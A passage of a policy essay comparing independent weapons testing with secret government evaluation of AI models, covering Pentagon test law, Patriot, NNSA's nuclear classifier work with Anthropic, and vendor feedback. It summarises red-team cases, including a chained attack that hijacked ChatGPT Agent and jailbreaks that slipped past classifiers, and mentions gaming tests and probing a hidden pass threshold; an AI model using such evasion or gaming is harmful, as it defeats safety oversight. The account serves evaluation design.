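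For a major weapon, the service's testers usually run the operational test, but they cannot start until the Director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The Director also decides how many units of the weapon to buy for the test, may send observers and has a right to all the Pentagon's records and data on the weapon. Computer modeling alone does not count as an operational test. Afterwards the Director writes a report giving separate opinions on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The congressional defense committees receive the report with the same wording as the Secretary of Defense, though the Secretary may attach comments. The Pentagon may not decide to go beyond a limited first production run until the committees have the report.

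The manufacturer's employees may not take part in the operational test, except in jobs that the Pentagon plans to give them when the weapon is used in combat. Under the same section of the U.S. Code, a contractor that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. The Director may hire an adviser who worked on the weapon only after finding in writing that there are enough safeguards to ensure impartiality, and the Pentagon's inspector general reviews each such waiver.

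The Sergeant York gun is early evidence that the separation can work. The defense secretary canceled it in August 1985 after it did badly in operational tests, even though the Pentagon had already spent about $1.8 billion on it.

### Patriot and the public video

Independent testing before production does not establish how well a weapon performs in war. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army fired Patriot missiles at the Scud missiles that Iraq launched against Israel and Saudi Arabia. In February, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it engaged. After the war, the Army claimed success rates of about 80 percent in Saudi Arabia and 50 percent in Israel, and in April 1992 it lowered these to about 70 and 40 percent. An Army general told Congress that "intercepted" in the President's statement meant only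 that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths.

Congress's audit agency, the GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), checked the Army's evidence. In September 1992 it reported that only about 9 percent of engagements had strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as Patriot fragments in the wreckage of a Scud or radar data showing debris in the air. The true success rate could have been higher, but GAO concluded that nobody had collected the data needed to determine it.

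Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague George Lewis studied news video of the engagements instead of the Army's files and found no clear case of a destroyed warhead. Postol told Congress that the success rate could be well under 10 percent, and possibly zero. Critics objected that television cameras are too slow to show whether a Patriot exploded close enough to a Scud, which moves more than 50 meters between two frames of ordinary video. Lewis and Postol replied that many misses were far larger than that and that some warheads could be seen exploding on the ground. A panel of physicists later reviewed the dispute for the American Physical Society and found their method sound.

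Secrecy nearly ended the argument in 1992, when Pentagon investigators told Postol that an article he had published on Patriot contained classified information. He said he had used only public sources.

One of Patriot's failures became public because it killed people. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery there had run for more than 100 hours without a restart, and a small rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 meters in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. The designers had expected crews to move and restart the system far more often. Israeli crews had reported the drift two weeks earlier, but the corrected software did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

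### Missile-defense targets and decoys

In May 2002 the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency began to classify the details of the targets and decoys in tests of its long-range interceptors. By then, interceptors had hit the target in four of six attempts, too few to estimate the true success rate precisely (the 95 percent interval runs from 22 to 96 percent). While the details were public, Postol and other critics had argued that the decoys looked so different from the warhead that the interceptor could easily tell them apart. After the details were classified, outsiders could no longer judge how hard each attempt had been.

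The agency's reason was that descriptions of the tests could help an enemy design better decoys. Philip Coyle, who had been Director of Operational Test and Evaluation until 2001, answered that the decoys were too simple to teach an enemy anything, and that secrecy would make it harder to see whether the tests became realistic. Coyle's argument was stronger for the tests already flown, but the agency's becomes stronger as the decoys become more realistic, because a description then reveals what the interceptor can and cannot distinguish. The agency still announced hits and misses, but a hit rate means little to someone who does not know how difficult the targets were. A model's score on secret tasks is hard to interpret for the same reason.

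A cleared tester could have examined the difficulty on everyone's behalf, but Congress was slow to provide for one. In 2008, six years after the classification, it gave the Director an explicit right to all of the Missile Defense Agency's test results, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. It did not extend the ban on full production before operational testing to missile defense until December 2017.

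### Public, controlled and classified reports

The Director also sends Congress a report every January on the past year's tests. The Director must send an unrestricted version at the same time if the report is classified or is controlled unclassified information, a label that agencies can apply without finding that disclosure would damage national security.

The Pentagon has repeatedly made these reports harder to get. It took them off its website after the attacks of September 2001, though people could still request printed copies. Tom Christie, a former Director, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "Why advertise that our weapons don't work". Christie wanted the reports back online, since anything too sensitive could go in the classified version. The reports returned, but under Lloyd Austin, defense secretary from 2021 to 2025, the Pentagon gave officials and lawmakers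 a controlled version with more detail than the public one (Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon’s Decision To Limit Details In Public Report*). The law required an unrestricted version only when the report was classified, until Congress extended the requirement to controlled reports in December 2022.

On 30 July 2026 the testing office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to open the collection, and an official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from it, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Classification law accepts that a collection can reveal more than its parts, but anyone who wanted these reports had had years to copy them. On 17 August POGO (2026) found that people who knew the addresses could still open the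 files on the Pentagon's website, and it has since posted links to them. The removal therefore hindered ordinary readers more than it hindered foreign intelligence services.

The controlled label can also cover a whole report. In July 2026 the Pentagon told GAO that everything in its yearly review of the F-35 fighter was controlled, a first in two decades of such reviews, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026).

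### The staff cuts of May 2025

The law requires the Director to have "sufficient professional staff". On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He said the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the cuts would save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office*, 2025).

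The positions that GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists for the testing office add up to 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Warren's office, citing another part of the same audit, gives 126 posts before the cut. The number of weapon programs the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although GAO notes that several factors contributed.

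The order also ended the office's contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that kept the Pentagon's raw test data. Staff could not use the central data for about two months, and some had to take on kinds of weapons they did not know well. Staff also lost access to some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO did not name a weapon in which this had happened, and the effect might take years to appear. Former officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that weapons might reach troops faster, but with less independent scrutiny.

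Secret programs have the weakest protection. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require the office to oversee them, and whether the Pentagon should keep its own store of test data instead of relying on a contractor's.

### Peer review between cleared laboratories

Nuclear weapons scientists review one another's work without publishing it. The United States has two laboratories that design nuclear explosives, Los Alamos and Livermore, which opened in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos. Neither has been able to settle a dispute by exploding a bomb since the country's last nuclear test explosion, in September 1992. The laboratories' directors give the government a yearly assessment of the weapons in their care, and the law requires them to use "red teams" of experts to challenge it. Reviewers from the other laboratory have clearances, their own computer codes and long experience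 with similar problems, so they can redo a calculation instead of just reading about it.

A committee of the National Academies judged in 2015 that this peer review was working well. The findings are secret, so there is no public count of the errors it has caught. Everyone inside a secret program can also share a mistake. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the bomb exploded with a force of about 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, a mistake they discovered from the explosion.

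JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, has advised the government since 1960, and parts of its record can be checked. In 2005 it reviewed Livermore's plan to ignite nuclear fusion with a giant laser in 2010 and concluded that early success was possible but unlikely. Livermore first achieved ignition in December 2022. In 2007 JASON reviewed Livermore's design for a new warhead and found that the laboratory needed much more work before it could certify the weapon without a test explosion. Congress then refused to fund the project. In 2006, however, JASON largely supported the laboratories' finding that the plutonium cores of most warheads would last at least a century.

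These cases show that cleared outsiders will contradict a powerful laboratory and can be right. But the cases are too few, and too likely to be the memorable ones, to show how many errors such reviewers miss. JASON also studies what its government sponsors ask it to. In 2019 the Pentagon let its contract with the group lapse, and the Energy Department's nuclear agency had to step in.

An AI evaluator could use the same method. Cleared scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories already work on testing AI models through the TRAINS Taskforce. They would need their own harness and some tasks of their own, or they would miss whatever the NSA's tests miss.

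### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Weapons contractors usually hold clearances and receive failure data. The law also requires the Director to ensure that safety concerns promptly reach the weapon's program manager. But an AI vendor's engineers often have neither a clearance nor a need to know, so the people who could fix a fault found by an independent tester might never learn the details.

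Weapons also change more slowly than AI models. The torpedoes that failed in 1943 had the same faults as those of 1941, and an operational test can take months because the weapon will still be in service years later. A vendor can replace a model within weeks, so a test that long would often end after the vendor had withdrawn the model. An AI tester therefore needs standing authority to test new versions, with a plan approved before they arrive.

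Test conditions are easier to specify for a weapon than for an AI model, but the difference is smaller than it first appears. A weapon's requirements can state the target, its speed and the range, whereas nobody can list everything a person might ask of a model. Yet the Patriot's specification didn't cover a missile battery running for 100 hours. For a hacking test, an evaluator can specify the network and the tools. It is much harder to specify the attacker, who takes the place of the "typical military users" in an operational test and may be more patient or better equipped than the evaluator assumed.

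The rule against involving the manufacturer is hard to apply to a model that the vendor runs on its own machines. The weapons law lets contractors do the jobs they would have in combat, and a vendor that runs its model for the military would fit that exception. Its staff would then maintain the system during the test, so the tester would need a log of every change they made.

In other ways, AI is easier to test than a missile. Each interceptor test destroys an expensive missile and its target, but an evaluator can run a copy of a model hundreds of times. After a model's release, outsiders can also try it on their own tasks, much as Postol used public video. They cannot reproduce the secret score, but if university researchers easily got a model to do something the agency had said it could not do, the agency would have to explain the difference.

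The most serious difference is the government's power to act on a bad result. Congress can hold up a weapon because the government is its buyer. Under the 2026 order, even a finding from a fully independent tester would not by itself delay a model's commercial release. The government has more leverage only when it is buying the model for its own use.

### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The table compares who does each job for a major weapon and for a model under Executive Order 14409, and who would do it under a proposal by the Federation of American Scientists.

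| Job | Major weapon | Model under the 2026 order | Model under the federation's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The military service that wants the weapon | The NSA with the Treasury and CISA | No change |
| Approving the test plan | The Director | No independent official | No independent official |
| Running the test | The service's operational testers | The NSA | A federally funded research center |
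| Judging whether the test was adequate | The Director | No independent official | The center describes its methods and the model's limitations |
| Making the decision | Pentagon officials, after Congress has the Director's report | The director of the NSA | The director of the NSA, with the center's report |

The NSA's conflict of interest differs from Newport's because the agency didn't build the models it judges. It has little reason to hide a model's faults, but Defense One reported that it wants access to models across the market, so it may gain from calling a model covered. The NSA also helped design the test and, like Newport, would be judging complaints about its own work. The people best placed to find errors in the answer keys would be the ones who had approved them.

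The order requires the agency's director to consult other officials, but being consulted doesn't oblige them to examine the tasks. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has to say both whether the weapon passed and whether the test was good enough. An AI tester with the same duty would have to state in writing whether the answer keys, the harness and the number of tasks were good enough to support the decision.

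### The proposal for federally funded assessors

In a memo that the Federation of American Scientists published on 9 October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposes assigning the testing to federally funded research and development centers. These are nonprofit institutions that work almost entirely for government sponsors. The memo, reprinted in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), names four centers, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. The centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so AI vendors cannot become important customers.

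The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks.
2. When a vendor volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns it to a center, and the vendor gives the center access.
3. The center tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs and code versions.
4. It sends the department a classified report that says, for each standard, whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it or is undetermined.
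5. The director of the NSA decides, using the report.

The third verdict is a real improvement, because "undetermined" is the honest answer when a score's margin of error includes the threshold.

Liu suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. The work would take an estimated 38 to 58 staff-years annually, with 20 to 30 for the tests, 12 to 18 for secure equipment and 6 to 10 for reports. That is less than 1 percent of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the Defense Department's centers. With 15 to 30 evaluations a year, the running costs would be $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. Liu describes the staffing figures as very general and says that a firm budget would need a formal estimate. If the department can't afford a full launch, it could pay for a one-year pilot.

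In the memo, Liu expects the gain in credibility from an extra assessor to be worth the added time. GAO has criticized such centers for weak oversight, contracts awarded without competition and work that drifts beyond their mission. Liu replies that these are problems of governance and cost, which do not much reduce the centers' technical ability. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the assessor is being added to improve the governance of the test. Liu also rejects the suggestion that CAISI should do the work, arguing that its budget is too small to test enough models within 30 days and that the order keeps authority with national security agencies.

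The centers would be independent of the vendors but much less independent of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would assign the work and pay for it, and the NSA sponsors the center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. In May 2025, the defense secretary issued a memo that ended the same institute's support contract with the weapons testing office. A center that expected the same treatment might hesitate to report that the NSA's benchmark was faulty. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the federation has separately proposed a new center under the Commerce Department. That center would be outside the NSA's chain of command, but it would have to set up secure rooms and assemble a cleared staff before it could run a secret test.

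Under Liu's plan, the center would also accept the benchmark without checking it. The center could catch a broken harness or a biased run, but the plan includes no step for finding wrong answer keys or badly chosen tasks. The government could easily fix this by having the center solve a random sample of the tasks without the key before testing any model, and by requiring the center's written approval of the test plan. Congress would have to pass a law to give the center several years of funding that neither the NSA nor the defense secretary could withdraw because of an unwelcome finding.

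## Telling the vendor what failed

An independent evaluator can confirm that a model is dangerous, but usually only the vendor can change it. Whether a repair works depends largely on how much the evaluator can tell the vendor.

### What a repair needs

An engineer starts with a failing example: the prompt, the model's response, and the settings and tools in use. Models answer with some randomness, so she runs the example many times to see how often it fails. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 20 attempts, someone who tries the prompt twice has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

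She then looks for the cause. The model may never have learned to withhold this kind of knowledge. The vendor's classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations as harmful or benign, may have missed the request. The product around the model may have routed the conversation around the classifier. Or the answer key may be wrong. Depending on the cause, the vendor needs to train the model further, improve the classifier, fix the routing or dispute the answer key with the evaluator.

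Training a model on a wrong verdict can damage it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a geometry problem that was labeled with the wrong answer in training. The model repeatedly worked out the correct area, 24, but gave the answer that training had rewarded, 48. Anthropic's staff could recognize the error because they could read the problem and the model's reasoning. A vendor told only that its model failed something in a secret set can't check whether the evaluator made a similar mistake.

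After making a change, the engineer reruns the failing example, along with variations on it and prompts that the model handled well before, because changes often make something else worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but accepted users' unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The re-test should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass any test for dangerous answers.

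Finally, the vendor has to confirm that the repair is running everywhere it should be. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing from the contractor chats for eleven months. An evaluator that tested only the public service would not have noticed they were missing.

### How much the evaluator can reveal

The table ranks six kinds of feedback, from the least revealing to the most.

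| Feedback | What the vendor can repair | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Nothing specific; it can only delay the model or tighten every safeguard | Which side of the threshold the model fell on |
| Scores by category | It can choose a subject to work on and write its own tests for it | Which subjects the agency tests and how the model does on each |
| Described failure types | A pattern of behavior that it can reproduce with its own prompts | In general terms, what the agency considers dangerous |
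| Synthetic prompts | Failures that also occur on the substitutes | Roughly where the agency draws the line between harmful and benign |
| Secret prompts shown to cleared vendor engineers | Real failures, if the engineers can explain the cause without the secret | The tasks, to a few people who are legally bound to protect them |
| Full transcripts for ordinary engineers | Any failure the vendor can reproduce | The tasks and the dangerous answers, to everyone with access to the vendor's records |

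More detailed feedback also makes it easier to tune a model to the test, whichever form it takes.

Category scores are less useful when the test is small. If an evaluator divides 200 prompts evenly among ten subjects, each subject gets 20. If failures in one subject then fall from five to two, the drop could easily be chance, so the vendor can't tell whether its fix worked.

Describing the type of failure often helps the vendor the most while disclosing the least. An evaluator might report that a model refuses a dangerous request at the start of a conversation but answers it after a long exchange. That description contains no weapons physics, and the vendor can look for the same behavior on subjects it already knows. Someone with classification authority would still have to confirm that the description was unclassified.

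Cleared engineers can investigate the real failures, but they can't share what they saw with uncleared colleagues. Retraining the model inside the classified network would take a lot of computing power, and the agency might have to treat the new weights as classified, since a model can repeat what it trained on. The engineers can help most by finding a cause they can state openly, such as a classifier that reads only the end of a long conversation. Their colleagues could then fix it without learning which classified prompt exposed it.

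### The nuclear tests of Claude

The best-documented attempt to repair a model after classified testing concerns nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. NNSA's experts red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Anthropic had prepared Claude for government use through Amazon's cloud business and believed that no other leading model had yet run in a Top Secret environment. NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found.

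In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that it had built with NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. They had developed it as follows:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in the secure environment for a year.
2. Drawing on those tests, NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was controlled but not classified, so NNSA could give it to Anthropic's team.
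3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate synthetic ones, some harmful and some benign, and ran the classifier on them.
5. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic revised its approach and repeated the test.

Because the prompts were synthetic, NNSA did not have to release classified material and Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

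The classifier labeled 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms, so all its errors were harmful prompts it missed. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described the errors as harmless conversations marked as harmful, but Axios later corrected this.

Anthropic did not give the number of prompts of each kind, but the percentages are enough to estimate the proportions. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, the overall error rate is 0.052 × *h*. Setting that equal to 0.038 gives *h* ≈ 0.73. If there were 300 prompts in total, the results would be as follows.

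| Expected label | Classifier said harmful | Classifier said benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | about 208 | about 11 | about 219 |
| Benign | 0 | about 81 | about 81 |

Eighty-one benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if they were a random sample of ordinary conversations, the true rate could be as high as 3.6 percent at 95 percent confidence. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

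Anthropic first used the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, where it produced some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because their prompts were deliberately alarming and a real weapons program would presumably be more careful.

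Anthropic did not report how often the classifier raises false alarms or misses conversations it should flag in real use, and it reported no test of the classifier on NNSA's own secret prompts. NNSA's findings about Claude itself are also unpublished. Outsiders therefore can't tell how dangerous Claude's nuclear answers were before the classifier, or how much of the danger it removed. The classifier also doesn't change the model itself, so it gives no protection against someone who runs stolen weights without it.

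It does have an advantage over retraining one model, because other vendors can build something similar. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that those vendors could work with NNSA in the same way.

Later documents add little about the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 state in the same words that Anthropic does not run its own nuclear tests, does not publish NNSA's results, and receives "only high-level metrics and guidance" from the agency. On the scale of feedback, that is roughly category scores and described failure types. The examples NNSA supplied for the classifier were a step further along that scale.

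It is unclear whether the testing continues. Around the end of February 2026, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The September 2026 card has sections on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear ones. The omission doesn't show that the testing ended, because Anthropic had by then replaced its combined category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with a chemical and biological one.

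### What vendors did with full details

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute worked with vendors in 2025 under far fewer restrictions. For example, CAISI built an attack that hijacked ChatGPT Agent by combining two software flaws. It initially thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections stood in the way, but then it found a way past those protections. It reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). If CAISI had reported only that it took control in half of its attempts, OpenAI would have had to find both flaws itself and work out how to combine them.

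The British institute's work on biological misuse took longer. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, it looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards on many different questions. OpenAI gave it access to unreleased safeguards, to versions of the models with some protections removed, and to the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. When the institute found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and the institute tried again.

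This work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product where harmful material could get in or out without triggering moderation, corrected how it enforced some policies, and trained some classifiers further. It could not have worked out from a single score which remedy each failure needed. By the end, the institute judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak by then took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

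*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a jailbreak disguised harmful conversations so that the classifiers guarding Claude missed them. Once Anthropic's engineers understood why the disguise worked, they redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. A vendor with only the failing prompt might have blocked that prompt and left other attacks of the same kind working.

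These are the companies' own accounts, and they naturally feature flaws that the companies repaired. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaborations but gives no count of unrepaired flaws.

OpenAI fixed the software flaws in a day and improved its biological safeguards over about three months, but the nuclear classifier appeared 16 months after NNSA began its tests. Secrecy explains only part of the difference. A software flaw has a definite place in the code, whereas Anthropic had to build its nuclear classifier from scratch. The biological work is still a useful precedent because its subject was also dangerous. The British institute was able to report how an attacker gets past a safeguard separately from the biology that the safeguard protects, and a nuclear evaluator could try to do the same.

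### Checking whether a repair worked

Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 30 of 200 secret prompts. The vendor makes a fix, the evaluator runs the same prompts again, and the model fails on 18. The evaluator tells the vendor only the two totals.

With nothing else to go on, the vendor can compare the totals as if they came from two separate sets of prompts. The failure rate fell from 15 to 9 percent, with an average of 12 percent, so the standard test gives

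z = (0.15 − 0.09) / √(0.12 × 0.88 × 2/200) ≈ 1.85

and a p-value of about 0.06. In other words, if the repair had done nothing, a difference this large would still appear about 6 percent of the time. That is just short of the usual standard of evidence, which is 5 percent.

The evaluator can do better because it knows what happened to each prompt.

| | Passed after the repair | Failed after the repair |
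|---|---|---|
| Failed before | 18 | 12 |
| Passed before | 164 | 6 |

The repair fixed 18 prompts and 6 others newly failed. The remaining 176 had the same result both times, so they don't help to show whether the model got better or worse. If the repair had done nothing, each of the 24 changed prompts would have been equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 is

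p = 2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,6)] / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.02

where C(24,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts from 24. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. The evaluator has stronger evidence than the vendor that the repair helped, and also knows that it may have done some harm.

Very different outcomes could produce the same totals. The p-value would be about 0.0005 if the repair had fixed 12 prompts and broken none, but about 0.11 if it had fixed all 30 original failures and caused 18 new ones. Evaluators should normally give the vendor both counts, such as "18 fixed, 6 new", because they distinguish these cases without revealing any prompts.

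The vendor still can't see the six new failures. It doesn't know whether they have a common cause or are worse than the 18 it fixed. Some may be due to chance, since even an unchanged model can pass a prompt on one run and fail it on the next. The evaluator can check by running those six prompts many times on both versions of the model. If only the new version fails them consistently, the evaluator should at least tell the vendor what kind of failures they are.

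Repeating only the 30 prompts that failed saves time but can overstate the vendor's improvement. An evaluator who did this would find 12 remaining failures and report a 60 percent reduction, when the reduction across the whole set was 40 percent. The evaluator might also credit the vendor for prompts that passed by chance. If each of the 30 prompts fails half the time, about 15 will pass on the second run even if the vendor has repaired nothing.

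### Repairs that work only on the substitutes

Whoever writes a synthetic prompt to stand in for a classified one has to remove whatever makes the original secret, and that may be the detail that caused the failure. If the vendor repairs its model with these substitutes, the model or classifier may learn to recognize them by their wording or general subject. The vendor will naturally test the repair on synthetic prompts too, so its results can look excellent while the failures on classified prompts continue.

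The evaluator can look for this by basing the substitutes on only half of its secret prompts. Suppose the 200 prompts in the example are split at random into two halves of 100, with 15 failures in each. The evaluator writes synthetic prompts that resemble the first half and gives them to the vendor. After the repair, 4 prompts fail in the first half and 14 in the second. The total is still 18, but nearly all the improvement is in the half the substitutes resembled. If the repair worked equally well on both halves, a gap this wide would arise only about 3 percent of the time. The evaluator should tell the vendor that the repair does not generalize, and write more varied substitutes before the next attempt.

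Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged harmless conversations about the news, which shows that a substitute test can also fail to reveal false alarms. Anthropic acknowledges that real conversations often fall into gray areas that synthetic data captures poorly. People who review flagged conversations will see the false alarms, but they normally won't see harmful conversations the classifier missed, so those errors can continue for a long time.

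An agency could avoid much of this uncertainty by running the vendor's classifier on its secret prompts, inside its own network, and telling the vendor only how many errors of each kind the classifier made. The vendor may be more willing to hand over a classifier than its main model's weights. NNSA and Anthropic may have done this, but Anthropic's published figures cover only the synthetic prompts.

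### Failures that are dangerous to describe

Some officials will object that a vendor should not be told about certain failures, even if it would help, because the description could itself help someone build a weapon. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work, according to *AI “Born Secret”?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A model's answer could be legally secret for the same reason.

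A vendor can get answers from its own model but usually doesn't know which are right, and a report of the model's failures can tell it. If a model proposes five designs and an evaluator marks only the third as a dangerous failure, the evaluator has told the vendor which design works. The NNSA procedure mostly avoided this problem because the agency confirmed labels for synthetic prompts, which did not require it to say whether any technical answer was correct. Enough labels on closely related prompts could still reveal what the agency considers sensitive, so it should refuse to rule on a long series of small variations.

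Vendors are similarly cautious. Anthropic included questions about engineering harmless organisms in its biological tests, partly to avoid creating "information hazards", meaning knowledge that could do harm simply by existing or becoming known. This made the test weaker, because nobody knew what score would indicate that a model could help design a weapon.

Withholding information also carries a risk, because a vendor that doesn't know where the danger lies may miss it or block far too much. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out the next level of danger from biological weapons as clearly as it wanted. It partly blamed restricted access to information, which limited its understanding of who might attempt such weapons and what help they would need.

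The harm from blocking too much depends on the subject. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask a commercial chatbot for details of a nuclear weapon's design, so a vendor can refuse a wide range of such questions with little harm. Blocking questions about hacking does more harm because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Anthropic admits that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1 block some harmless work because it chose a wide safety margin. A vendor that received vague feedback from a classified test would probably widen that margin further.

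Secrecy is easiest to justify for the dangerous answer, and much less often justified for the way a user obtained it. An evaluator can usually withhold the answer and still report that the safeguard failed in long conversations or in a particular language. Sometimes the two can't be separated, for instance when the model fails only on one technical point that the agency can't mention. The evaluator should then tell the vendor that an undisclosed failure remains, and suggest a broader subject to block until the agency can say more. An agency that discovers a failure during its own secret use of a model must also decide how much to tell the vendor.

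Someone should also have to justify each decision to withhold. The evaluator can record who made the decision, what harm disclosure would do, and what event would make withholding unnecessary. For example, if a hacking task depends on an unpatched weakness in a real network, the reason to withhold largely disappears once the network's owner fixes the weakness. The evaluator can then ask for permission to show the vendor the transcript.

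## Issuing a certificate: lessons from cryptography

After a vendor repairs its model and the evaluator retests it, prospective users still need a short statement of the result that they can rely on. Buyers of encryption equipment have a similar need. Few of them can judge a cipher (a method of scrambling messages), and some ciphers are secret, so buyers rely on certificates. Governments have certified both public and secret encryption for decades. Several of the secret designs have since become public, so outsiders can now check how good the secret reviews were.

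### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". Only the key, a number or phrase that the correspondents share, must stay secret. Kerckhoffs wanted armies to choose ciphers that would remain secure if published, though he did not ask them to publish them. Many clerks and manufacturers have to know the method, the enemy may capture a machine that contains it, and replacing it can take years, whereas correspondents can change a key in minutes.

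The mathematician Claude Shannon expressed the same idea as "the enemy knows the system". Financial Cryptography (2004) quotes him but is skeptical of the principle, correctly noting that many systems that rely on obscurity work well enough. However, their owners can't tell how long the obscurity will last.

In a classified evaluation, the tasks and their answers are the closest thing to a cryptographic key. An evaluator who followed Kerckhoffs would keep only those secret and publish the harness, the scoring rules and the way it chooses tasks. Outsiders could then search the harness for errors, and if a task leaked, the evaluator would lose only that task instead of the whole test.

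The principle doesn't fit AI evaluation perfectly. Knowing how a cipher works reveals nothing about its key, because the key is random, but test items are chosen deliberately, and a published account of how an agency chooses them may reveal which weaknesses it worries about. A vendor can also tune its model to published scoring rules. The principle is still a useful check on each thing an evaluator wants to hide. A test is fragile if its scores would become worthless once vendors learned how the harness worked, because contractors and former staff will know too.

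The hidden threshold in the NSA's test would make a poor cryptographic key because it has so few possible values. If it is a whole number from 0 to 100, a vendor that could submit models whose scores it already knew would need at most seven pass-or-fail answers to find it, halving the range each time. A real vendor would need more, since it can only estimate how its models will score, but repeated tests would still gradually reveal the threshold.

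### Public certification under FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encrypting inside a product. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive unclassified information must use validated modules. Anyone can read the requirements, though much of the text is in international standards that readers have to buy. There are four levels, and the higher ones add protection against physical attack. Validation works as follows:

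1. The vendor hires an accredited private laboratory.
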